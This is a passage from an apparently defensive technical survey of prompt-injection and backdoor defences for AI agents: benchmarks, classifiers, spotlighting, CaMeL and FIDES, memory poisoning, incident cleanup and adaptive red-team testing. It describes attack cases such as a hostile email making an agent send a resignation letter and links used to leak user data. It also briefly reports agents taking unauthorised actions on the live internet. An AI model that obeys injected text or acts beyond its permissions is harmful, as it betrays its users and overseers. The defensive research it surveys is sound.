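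In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described a similar loop for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its successes and failures. Before settling on an injection, the attacking model can test it in a simulator that shows how the browser agent would reason and act, then revise it and try again. Outside attackers normally can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do.

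In one attack found this way, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a hostile email in the user's inbox and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead. After OpenAI trained a new version of the model on attacks like this, the agent pointed out the injection to the user. The post gave no success rates from before and after the update. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like fraud, will probably never be fully solved.

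If attacks succeed less often as such a loop runs, the model may have become better at telling whose instructions to follow, or it may only have learned the patterns in one program's attacks. Developers can find out which by reserving some types of attack for testing and by inviting outsiders to attack the trained model.

Training can also make a model too suspicious. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor and refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably, but also refused more legitimate ones. However, a model can resist injection well without refusing more requests, so tests of refusal are a poor guide to resistance to injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, yet refused malicious requests from users less often than any other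 model in the comparison.

### Reading the published injection rates

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often include figures for prompt injection, but these are hard to compare. VentureBeat contrasts OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with a rate of 31.5% for one of Anthropic's models. OpenAI's score is the share of known attacks on one kind of task that the model resisted. Anthropic's rate is the share of attack attempts that succeeded in 129 browser environments, where the attacker changed its approach in response to the model.

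Reporting a success rate instead of a failure rate can also make a change look small. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4-thinking, had scored 0.998, so the drop to 0.963 means that the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

Attack success depends even more on the setting and the number of attempts. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reports that when the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With the safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%.

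By June 2026, an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts at each coding scenario had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). The risk to a user depends on whether 0.41% is a share of scenarios or of attempts. If it is a share of attempts, and attempts are independent, an attacker who used all 200 would succeed at least once 56% of the time. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on a test by the security company Gray Swan.

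A fair comparison requires running the same attacks on every model. *FrontierBreach*, a test by the security company PromptArmor, does this by inserting attacks based on real incidents into long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks aim at serious harm, including data theft and ransomware. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
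|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

All the published percentages are multiples of 1/210, so each model probably faced 210 attacks. If so, 21 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.2, 16 against GPT-6 Astra and five against Gemini 4 Carbon. The formula for comparing two error rates gives a *z* of 0.9 for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which is well within chance, and 3.2 for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. The uncertainty is larger if the 210 attacks were 42 scenarios repeated five times, as the setting "*k* = 5" suggests, because repeats of one scenario tend to give the same result.

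The gap between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 suggests that a developer can greatly improve resistance between versions, while the two Kimi models show that a later version can also be worse. The rates are a weaker guide to the risk a user faces, because PromptArmor looked for attacks that succeed on the strongest models and ran every model at medium effort. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may give different results.

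### Catching a trigger as the input arrives

Filters can help when a company suspects that its classifier has a backdoor but can't repair it. STRIP, which Yansong Gao and colleagues published in 2019, looks for pictures whose classification is suspiciously hard to change. The filter blends the incoming picture with, say, 100 clean pictures chosen at random and runs the classifier on every blend. If the incoming picture is clean, blending obscures its contents and the classifier's answers vary. A trigger usually survives the blending, so the classifier keeps choosing the attacker's label.

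The filter measures this with the average entropy of the answers:

*H* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *p*ₙᵢ log₂ *p*ₙᵢ

where *N* is the number of blends and *p*ₙᵢ is the probability of label *i* for blend *n*. If the classifier typically splits its probability 50%, 30% and 20% among three labels, *H* is about 1.5. If it gives one label 99% and another 1%, *H* is 0.08. The defender measures *H* for pictures known to be clean and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them, such as 1%, falls below it.

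STRIP missed less than 1% of triggered pictures in tests on three small image datasets, with the false positive rate set at 1%. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a rented model, but it requires a hundred extra runs for every picture. STRIP depends on the trigger working in any picture. An attacker can instead plant a backdoor that responds only when the trigger appears on, for example, a stop sign. Blending in other pictures then disturbs the stop sign, so the classifier's answers vary and STRIP accepts the picture.

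### Classifiers for injected text

The usual filter for prompt injection is a small language model trained on examples of hostile and harmless text. Before a passage reaches the main model, the filter estimates the probability that it contains an attack. In 2025, Meta released one such filter, Prompt Guard 2, which anyone can download. According to Meta, the larger version catches 97.5% of attacks in English with a false positive rate of 1%.

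The filter was less effective in an agent. Sahana Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta tested it in *LlamaFirewall* (2025) on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks with injected instructions. The attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 7.5%, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 47.7% to 47.0%. They then added a second language model that read the agent's reasoning and checked whether it was still pursuing the user's goal. With both filters, 1.75% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks.

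False alarms add up because an agent reads so many passages. Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so an application must split long documents into passages. Suppose an agent handles 500 tasks a day and reads 40 web pages per task, with an average of ten passages per page. The filter then checks 200,000 passages a day. At a false positive rate of 1%, it raises about 2,000 false alarms. If 20 passages contain injections, it catches 19 or 20 of them, so about one alarm in a hundred is real.

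The effect on single tasks is worse. Each involves 400 passages, so if errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

An agent that stopped at every alarm would finish very few tasks. For 95% of harmless tasks to run without an alarm, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.013%. In practice, errors cluster on certain kinds of page, so fewer tasks would be affected, but those tasks might fail every time. Instead of stopping, an application can delete the flagged passages. The agent then loses an average of four passages in 400, and can often complete the task without them unless one contained what the user was looking for.

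Filters tend to wrongly flag harmless text that contains words common in attacks, such as "ignore". In *InjecGuard*, Hao Li and colleagues (2024) wrote 339 harmless texts containing such words, and the accuracy of several leading filters dropped to about 60%, not far above guessing. A company's security staff would be affected most, because their mail is full of these words.

Filters that look for familiar attack wording also miss attacks phrased differently, as Microsoft's detector missed the EchoLeak email. A sentence such as "please send the signed contract to the new address below" could be an injection or an ordinary request from a colleague, and a filter can't tell which from the text alone.

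### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting leaves the text in place but makes its origin clearer to the model. Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). The simplest puts special marks before and after the document and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. An attacker who guesses the marks can fake the end of the document.

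Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that a sentence reaches the model as "Please^book^the^room". The developer tells the model to treat text with this symbol as material to work on and not to follow instructions in it. Because the symbol runs through the whole document, an attacker gains nothing by faking the document's end, and the application can choose a new symbol for each request. The third version converts the document into a code such as Base64, which looks nothing like ordinary instructions. Weaker models can't read such text reliably and make more mistakes when working with it.

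In tests on GPT models, spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%, with little effect on task performance. It requires no training or access to the weights, so it is one of the few defences that any company can quickly add to a rented model. But it relies on the model following an instruction, and the tests used fixed attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Inserting symbols between words can also damage documents in which spacing matters, such as program code.

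### Other languages, images and sound

A filter protects a model only against inputs that the filter can process at least as well as the model can. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 has an AUC of 0.995 in English but 0.942 in a test covering several languages. If the main model can process all of these languages, an attacker can pick one that the filter handles badly. The same problem arises with coded text that the model can decode and the filter can't.

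Many models also accept images and audio. Jain and colleagues describe attacks that hide instructions in these inputs, which text filters don't check. An application can extract visible text from an image and pass it to the filter, but this doesn't help when the attack consists of slight changes to the pixels. The parts of a model that process images often come from ordinary image models and inherit their weakness to adversarial examples. Of the 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities that Jain and colleagues compare in detail, 58 involve images or video and only nine involve audio, so defenders know much less about attacks that use audio.

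Using the main model as its own filter removes the gap in ability between filter and model, but an injection that works on the model may also get past the filter. Suppose 5% of attacks fool the model and the filter misses 10% of all attacks. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, 0.5% of attacks succeed. If the filter misses half of the attacks that fool the model, 2.5% succeed, although its overall miss rate is unchanged. Developers should therefore test a filter on the attacks that work without it. A high detection rate on a general collection may come mostly from crude attacks that the model would resist anyway. This may partly explain why Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks in one test but prevented little more than half of the otherwise successful ones in AgentDojo.

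## Limiting what a misled model can do

Training and filters let some injections through, so developers also need to limit the harm a model can do when it obeys one. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fraudulent invoices for about $88,000 that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails looked like ordinary fraud to a person but also contained invisible instructions for AI agents.

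Suppose Ana's assistant can read her email and send messages. She asks it to summarise today's emails about a project and send the summary to Bob. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward her other mail to an outsider. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this email also decides what to do next, so if the instruction misleads the model, the agent can send anything to anyone.

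*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce the rules outside it, much as an operating system restricts an untrusted program. This fits the NCSC's view of the model as a deputy that attackers will sometimes confuse.

### How CaMeL handles one request

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides the work between two models and ordinary software. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains it with a short program for sending a message, and Ana's request works the same way.

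The first model, called the privileged model, receives Ana's request and a description of the tools, but none of her email. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, the program might be:

```
emails  = search_inbox("project", today)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_email(to=bob, body=summary)
```

Here `bob` is the address that Ana typed in her request. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the emails under the name `emails` and never shows them to the privileged model.

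On the second line, the interpreter passes the emails to the other model, called the quarantined model, which has no tools. The hidden instruction may mislead this model, but it can only return text. The interpreter stores that text as the value of `summary`, then runs the third line as written. As in a parameterised SQL query, the program's structure is fixed before any untrusted text arrives.

An attacker can still influence the values a fixed program uses. If Ana hadn't given Bob's address, the program might have used the quarantined model to find it in the emails. A hostile email could then have supplied the outsider's address instead, and the program would have sent the summary there.

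CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a small function called a policy, which examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A policy for `send_email` might require that the recipient's address came from Ana. This would stop the message to the outsider, but it would also stop the message if the address found in the emails really was Bob's, because the policy checks where the address came from, not whether it is right.

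### Fewer attacks, fewer finished tasks

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent hands work to specialised agents, such as one for email and one for the calendar. The tests used no policies, so the results show only the effect of fixing each program in advance. The table gives the attack success rates for each model, based on 949 attacked tasks in each configuration.

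| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all passed from one agent to another. The coordinating agent included outside text in its request to a second agent, whose privileged model then treated that text as a user's instructions. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension, prevents this by sending instructions and data separately. Its interpreter is meant to reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

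Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing the data. If Ana asks her assistant to "do what Bob asks in his last email", the privileged model cannot write the program, because the actions are in the email.

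Policy checks can further reduce the number of tasks a system completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's checks halved the share of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

CaMeL showed no benefit for GPT-5.5 in the attack tests, since no attack succeeded without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the tests used AgentDojo's standard attacks and that stronger, adaptive ones might succeed. With a model this resistant, whether CaMeL is worth using depends on how much harm a single successful attack could do. An assistant that can email confidential contracts probably needs it, while one that can only send Ana reminders may not.

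### Successors to CaMeL

CaMeL checks each action against its policies just before the action happens, so a program may run for a long time before a policy stops it from finishing. Nikolaou's system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it starts. It converts the program into a map of which steps can follow which, then uses a model checker to search every path through the map for one that breaks a rule, such as a ban on sending messages to untrusted recipients. If the checker finds such a path, the privileged model receives a description of it and rewrites the program. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole run, for example that the program must eventually close every support ticket it opens. It treats loops approximately, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

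Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write branches in advance for what might appear. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four in AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the restriction. Policies are also hard to write for these agents, because the effect of a click depends on what the screen shows at that point.

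Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tags. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" if a confidential email does not mention a takeover. If the email does mention one, the change never runs, so the interpreter doesn't mark the variable as confidential, and the program can send the "yes" to anyone. A hostile email cannot add these lines, but the privileged model might write similar code for an innocent reason. CaMeL also retries failed programs, and each retry can reveal one more bit about the data that caused the policy to block the program.

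Garby's group designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every operation carries the tags along, and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its tracking is sound. An agent written in LLMbda, with its checks always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

### Planning step by step with FIDES

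*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one action at a time, so it does not need a complete program in advance. FIDES keeps untrusted text away from that model by storing the text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name.

Every value has two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. A value computed from *a* and *b* is trusted only if both are, and its permitted readers are

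*R*(*a*, *b*) = *R*(*a*) ∩ *R*(*b*)

that is, the people who may read both. FIDES can then require that only trusted information influences the choice of an important action, and that everyone who receives a message may read its contents. This second rule can be inconvenient. If the permitted readers of an email are its sender and recipients, a supplier's email to Ana has two readers, Ana and the supplier. A summary that draws on it and on an email from Bob to Ana has only Ana as a permitted reader, so the assistant can't send it to Bob.

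The planning model sometimes needs information from an email before it can choose an action. It can have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether any email contains a meeting request. A policy may let the answer influence the next action, because a single "yes" or "no" cannot carry an instruction. The planning model can also open the variable that holds the email and read the whole text, but FIDES then treats the conversation as untrusted and blocks important actions.

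Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without policies and none against either agent with policies. FIDES without policies allowed 21, so hiding text in variables did not stop every attack by itself. The researchers did not count attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking confidential data. Using a better planning model, OpenAI's o1, recovered some of the lost tasks and raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%.

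### Simpler designs

Many applications need less flexibility than CaMeL or FIDES provides. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The table applies them to Ana's assistant.

| Design | How the assistant works | What a hostile email can still do |
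|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks from a list of ready-made actions and never reads the results | Nothing, but the assistant can't summarise mail |
| Plan, then execute | Fixes its list of actions before it reads any mail | Change what a message says |
| Map-reduce | Has a separate model answer one narrow question about each email | Get itself put in the wrong category |
| Dual LLM | Plans with one model and reads mail with another that has no tools | Change the values that the second model returns |
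| Code, then execute | Writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change values, within the limits of any policy |
| Context minimisation | Deletes the user's request before it writes the answer | Mislead the answer, since this design guards against hostile requests |

Ana could combine these designs. An action selector would be enough to turn on an out-of-office reply, but summarizing the mail requires a model that reads it.

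### Exactly what is guaranteed

If CaMeL works as designed, a hostile email cannot add an action to the program, and the program cannot take an action that the policy forbids. This holds even if the email completely misleads the quarantined model. It assumes that the interpreter tracks the tags correctly, that every route to the mailbox and the network passes through the interpreter, and that Ana has not pasted hostile text into her request. It also assumes that the policy forbids everything she wants forbidden. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls checking this last assumption an open research problem.

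An email can still influence which of the planned actions the program takes. If the program accepts a meeting when the supplier confirms and cancels it otherwise, a false confirmation will get the meeting accepted. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their tests, a fake cookie notice triggered a branch that the privileged model had written for real cookie notices, and the agent clicked on an advertisement.

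Even with these guarantees, the summary could be false. A hostile email could insert a false claim that a supplier has changed its bank account, and Bob might then pay a criminal. The summary could also carry a new injection to Bob's assistant. A policy that allowed only trusted text in messages would prevent both, but it would also stop Ana from ever sending a summary of mail from outsiders.

FIDES guarantees that confidential data does not flow directly to people who are not allowed to read it. It does not prevent an observer from inferring confidential information from the agent's choices. If the agent contacts a lawyer only after reading certain emails, an observer can infer something about those emails from the fact that it sent the message.

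### Sandboxes, permissions and human approval

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files a program can open and which computers it can contact. It contains damage well when an agent runs code, but it can't stop an assistant that is allowed to send email from sending an unwanted one. It is also much less effective with an open network connection. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access for hacking tests with some safeguards switched off. In 19 of 122 attempts, the agents took unauthorised action on the live internet, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who tracks such incidents on his blog. No injection prompted these actions, so sandbox limits also matter when a model misbehaves on its own.

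Narrow permissions reduce what any attack can reach. If Ana's assistant could read only one folder and write only to colleagues, a hostile email could not make it send her mail to an outsider, though it could still get the assistant to ask a colleague to approve a payment. Permissions between agents matter too. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reports that a single edit permission in Google's AI platform was enough for one compromised agent to take over every other agent in its project.

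Asking Ana to approve each message would stop many attacks if she read every draft carefully. She could still miss data hidden in invisible characters, and people who see many requests tend to approve them all. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid developers by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic reports that auto mode, a classifier that reviews commands in its coding agent Claude Code, would have blocked 89% of those commands.

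The comparison is good evidence against relying on constant approval, but auto mode would still have missed about one dangerous command in nine. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 injection attempts failed against three of its models in auto mode. Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. The attack used a malicious download and no hostile instructions, so the injection tests did not cover it. Willison agrees with Rehberger that agents exposed to attackers should run in a sandbox with restricted network access. Approval then works best for a few serious actions that a person can judge, such as sending a contract to a new address.

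### Loose policies and open channels

A policy can fail by allowing slightly too much. Claude's tool for reading web pages could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, with an exception for links on pages it had already opened. The restriction was meant to stop the model from putting private data into an address it made up. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher had used the exception to get a user's name, home city and employer. Claude was allowed to open every address on the researcher's site, and the links it chose spelled out this information. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

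A list of trusted sources can also be too broad. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions, as an anti-abuse measure. The company says it will stop. A policy of trusting text from any well-known company would have let those prompts through.

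Other failures come through unguarded channels. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant started certain tasks when the user clicked, but it did not check that the click was real. Another browser extension could therefore fake a click and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. The risk was greatest when the user had set the assistant to act without asking. Tags on the text of emails would not have helped, because the command seemed to come from the user.

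In an earlier Claude Code flaw, developers had exempted a network command from approval because it seemed harmless. The command looks up the name of a computer, and the name can contain data, so an injection could use it to send out passwords and keys. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks, all of which involved information reaching somewhere it shouldn't have. This suggests that developers should list every way information can leave a system before they write policies for the obvious ones.

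### Cleaning up after an injection

If the hostile email succeeds and the assistant forwards some of Ana's mail, deleting the email does not undo the forwarding. The first step is to stop the assistant and revoke every password, key and access token that it could use or read, because an attacker can keep using stolen copies from another computer. People must be able to stop the assistant and revoke its access without its help. In some of Rehberger's tests, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

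The investigator then uses the logs to list everything the assistant read, changed and sent after it opened the hostile email. Useful logs contain the full text of each tool's results as well as the assistant's actions. If the system tags its values, the investigator can also use the tags to trace everything derived from the email. Replaying the logged session with and without the email, in an isolated copy of the system, shows which actions depended on it.

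Investigators need to check planted files as carefully as the original email. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy showed that instructions hidden in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word copy those instructions into new documents, which could then affect others. Deleting the first document leaves the copies in place, so investigators have to search every file that the assistant wrote or edited. According to Willison, Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before Måløy published, and still had no fix for the whole class of attack.

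### Why memory makes recovery harder

Many assistants save notes about one session for use in later ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on this memory, describes the process with two formulas:

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

*c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

At the start of session *t*, the retrieval step *ρ* selects the memories *c*ₜ that seem relevant to the user's request *x*ₜ. After the session, the update *U* combines the old memory *M*ₜ₋₁ with the session record *τ*ₜ to make the new memory *M*ₜ. If Ana's assistant reads a hostile email in session 40, false information from it can enter *M*₄₀ and be retrieved in session 70, after she has deleted the email. The update after session 70 then adds new notes to the memory, and these may repeat the false information in other words.

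In an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, a single hostile web page or document placed an instruction in the app's memory, and the app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker. Memory can also reinforce bad behaviour. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) explains that an agent may save a harmful action as a successful one, and so repeat it, if nothing marked the action as a mistake.

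*From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes how an agent can relapse after a correction if the hostile memory is still in storage, so telling the assistant about its mistake is not enough to repair it. Defences against prompt injection also only partly cover memory, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). For example, a filter that checks incoming email may not check the same text when the assistant later reads it from its own notes. CaMeL's tags would help in later sessions only if the system saved them along with each memory.

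The most thorough repair is to restore the memory from before the injection, *M*₃₉ in the example, and rebuild it from the logs of later sessions. The rebuild should leave out the hostile email and any session that retrieved a memory derived from it. This requires old copies of the memory and complete logs, and Ana loses whatever the assistant learned in the omitted sessions.

A smaller repair is possible if the assistant records where each memory came from. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal by the security company Forcepoint to store each memory with its source, a risk score and whether the user confirmed it. The system would hold back a new memory that contradicts an old one until the user decides between them. An investigator could use the source records to delete everything that came from the hostile email, unless the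 assistant had merged it with other notes. When nobody is sure which memories are hostile, DREAM, the method in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, gradually weakens suspicious ones and strengthens useful ones.

The investigator should then give the repaired assistant ordinary requests and compare its actions with those of a copy that uses the memory from before the injection. Some requests should involve the subject of the hostile email, because an assistant retrieves only memories that seem relevant. In Forcepoint's example, a web page plants the name of a false travel agency, and nothing happens until the user's flight is cancelled a month later. A period without incidents after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked. If a leftover memory comes up in 2% of sessions, independently each time, there is about a 36% chance that it won't come up in 50 sessions.

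## Testing a fix by attacking it

To find out whether a repair will hold, somebody has to try to defeat it. Suppose the developer of Ana's assistant trains the model to ignore the hostile email, then replays that email 50 times. If the assistant never forwards anything, the developer has shown only that it resists that email. The model may have learned to ignore emails containing one phrase, which the attacker's next email may not contain. Similarly, a repaired image classifier that ignores a trigger in the corner of a picture may still respond to the same trigger in the middle.

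### A test plan

Testers should start by writing down the threat model, so that everyone agrees beforehand which successful attacks count against the repair. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a realistic threat model for a model OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The attacking model can change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's own instruction files. It typically sees the user's latest message and can try a limited number of attacks on the target. For Ana's assistant, the equivalent is an outsider who can email her and test drafts on another copy of the assistant. The plan should also set the number of attempts. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated attacks, recommends stating that number with every success rate.

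Before the repair begins, the testers set aside some attacks and, for a backdoor, some variants of the trigger. Nobody may use these for training or tuning. The testers should set aside whole types of attack, because a reworded training example is too similar to count as unseen. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), for example, uses six types of fixed attack for training and five others for testing. If developers study a reserved attack to improve the repair, the testers need a new one.

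The testers must also be free to adapt. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of adaptive attacker, and a thorough test allows both. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, and an iterative-adaptive attacker revises each attempt after seeing how the last one went.

The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how thorough the testers were. In a study by He and colleagues, two programs attacked the same small model on 560 practice tasks. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, one program found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection. Under the strongest of three unseen attacks, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 cases and the other copy in 11. Comparing the two failure rates gives a *z* of 1.8,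 so chance could explain the gap, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers attribute it partly to programs that find one trick and keep rewording it. Testers should therefore count how many different tricks they have tried.

An agent that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious resists injections but is useless. The test plan therefore needs ordinary tasks, both with and without an attack. Narisetty and colleagues propose comparing the defended agent's completed tasks with those of an undefended one, and counting how often the agent asks the user for approval. They also state in advance what each result would mean, which makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterward.

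Finally, the testers repeat the plan whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed why in January 2025, when it tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on this version using some of the tasks and tried them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

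### How earlier defences failed

Researchers who worked on adversarial examples had already learned to distrust fixed attacks. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine published defences for image classifiers. Seven made useful gradients hard to compute, so standard attacks, which use gradients to find harmful changes to a picture, failed even though such changes still existed. Attacks designed to work around the missing gradients defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more defences. The developers had tried to test these with adaptive attacks, but their attacks had been too weak or had not targeted the part of the defence that mattered.

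*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on language models then repeated the mistake. Developers mostly tested their defences against fixed sets of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs that used little computing power and were not adapted to the defence.

### The twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences of four kinds:

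- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and RPO adds wording optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
- Three train the model on attacks. These are StruQ, MetaSecAlign (a successor to SecAlign) and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks.
- Four are filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the suspect text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions.

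The researchers used four kinds of attack, choosing the ones they expected to work against each defence. All four repeat a loop of proposing a text, scoring the response and revising the most promising attempts. The researchers used the gradient attack, which needs white-box access, only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a model learned from its scores over 32 sessions of five rounds per case. In the search attack, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. The fourth was a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break 40 challenges for $20,000 in prizes.

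In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and in 98% of cases against RPO. Data Sentinel had missed almost no attacks in its original evaluation, but the attackers could redirect the model to another task about as well as if it had no defence. Against MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time on one model when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% when the attacker did.

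The table compares a fixed attack from AgentDojo with the search attack on two models. Each search rate is the share of 80 attacked tasks in which at least one attempt succeeded. The last column gives ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
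| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. On Gemini, PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other defences, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

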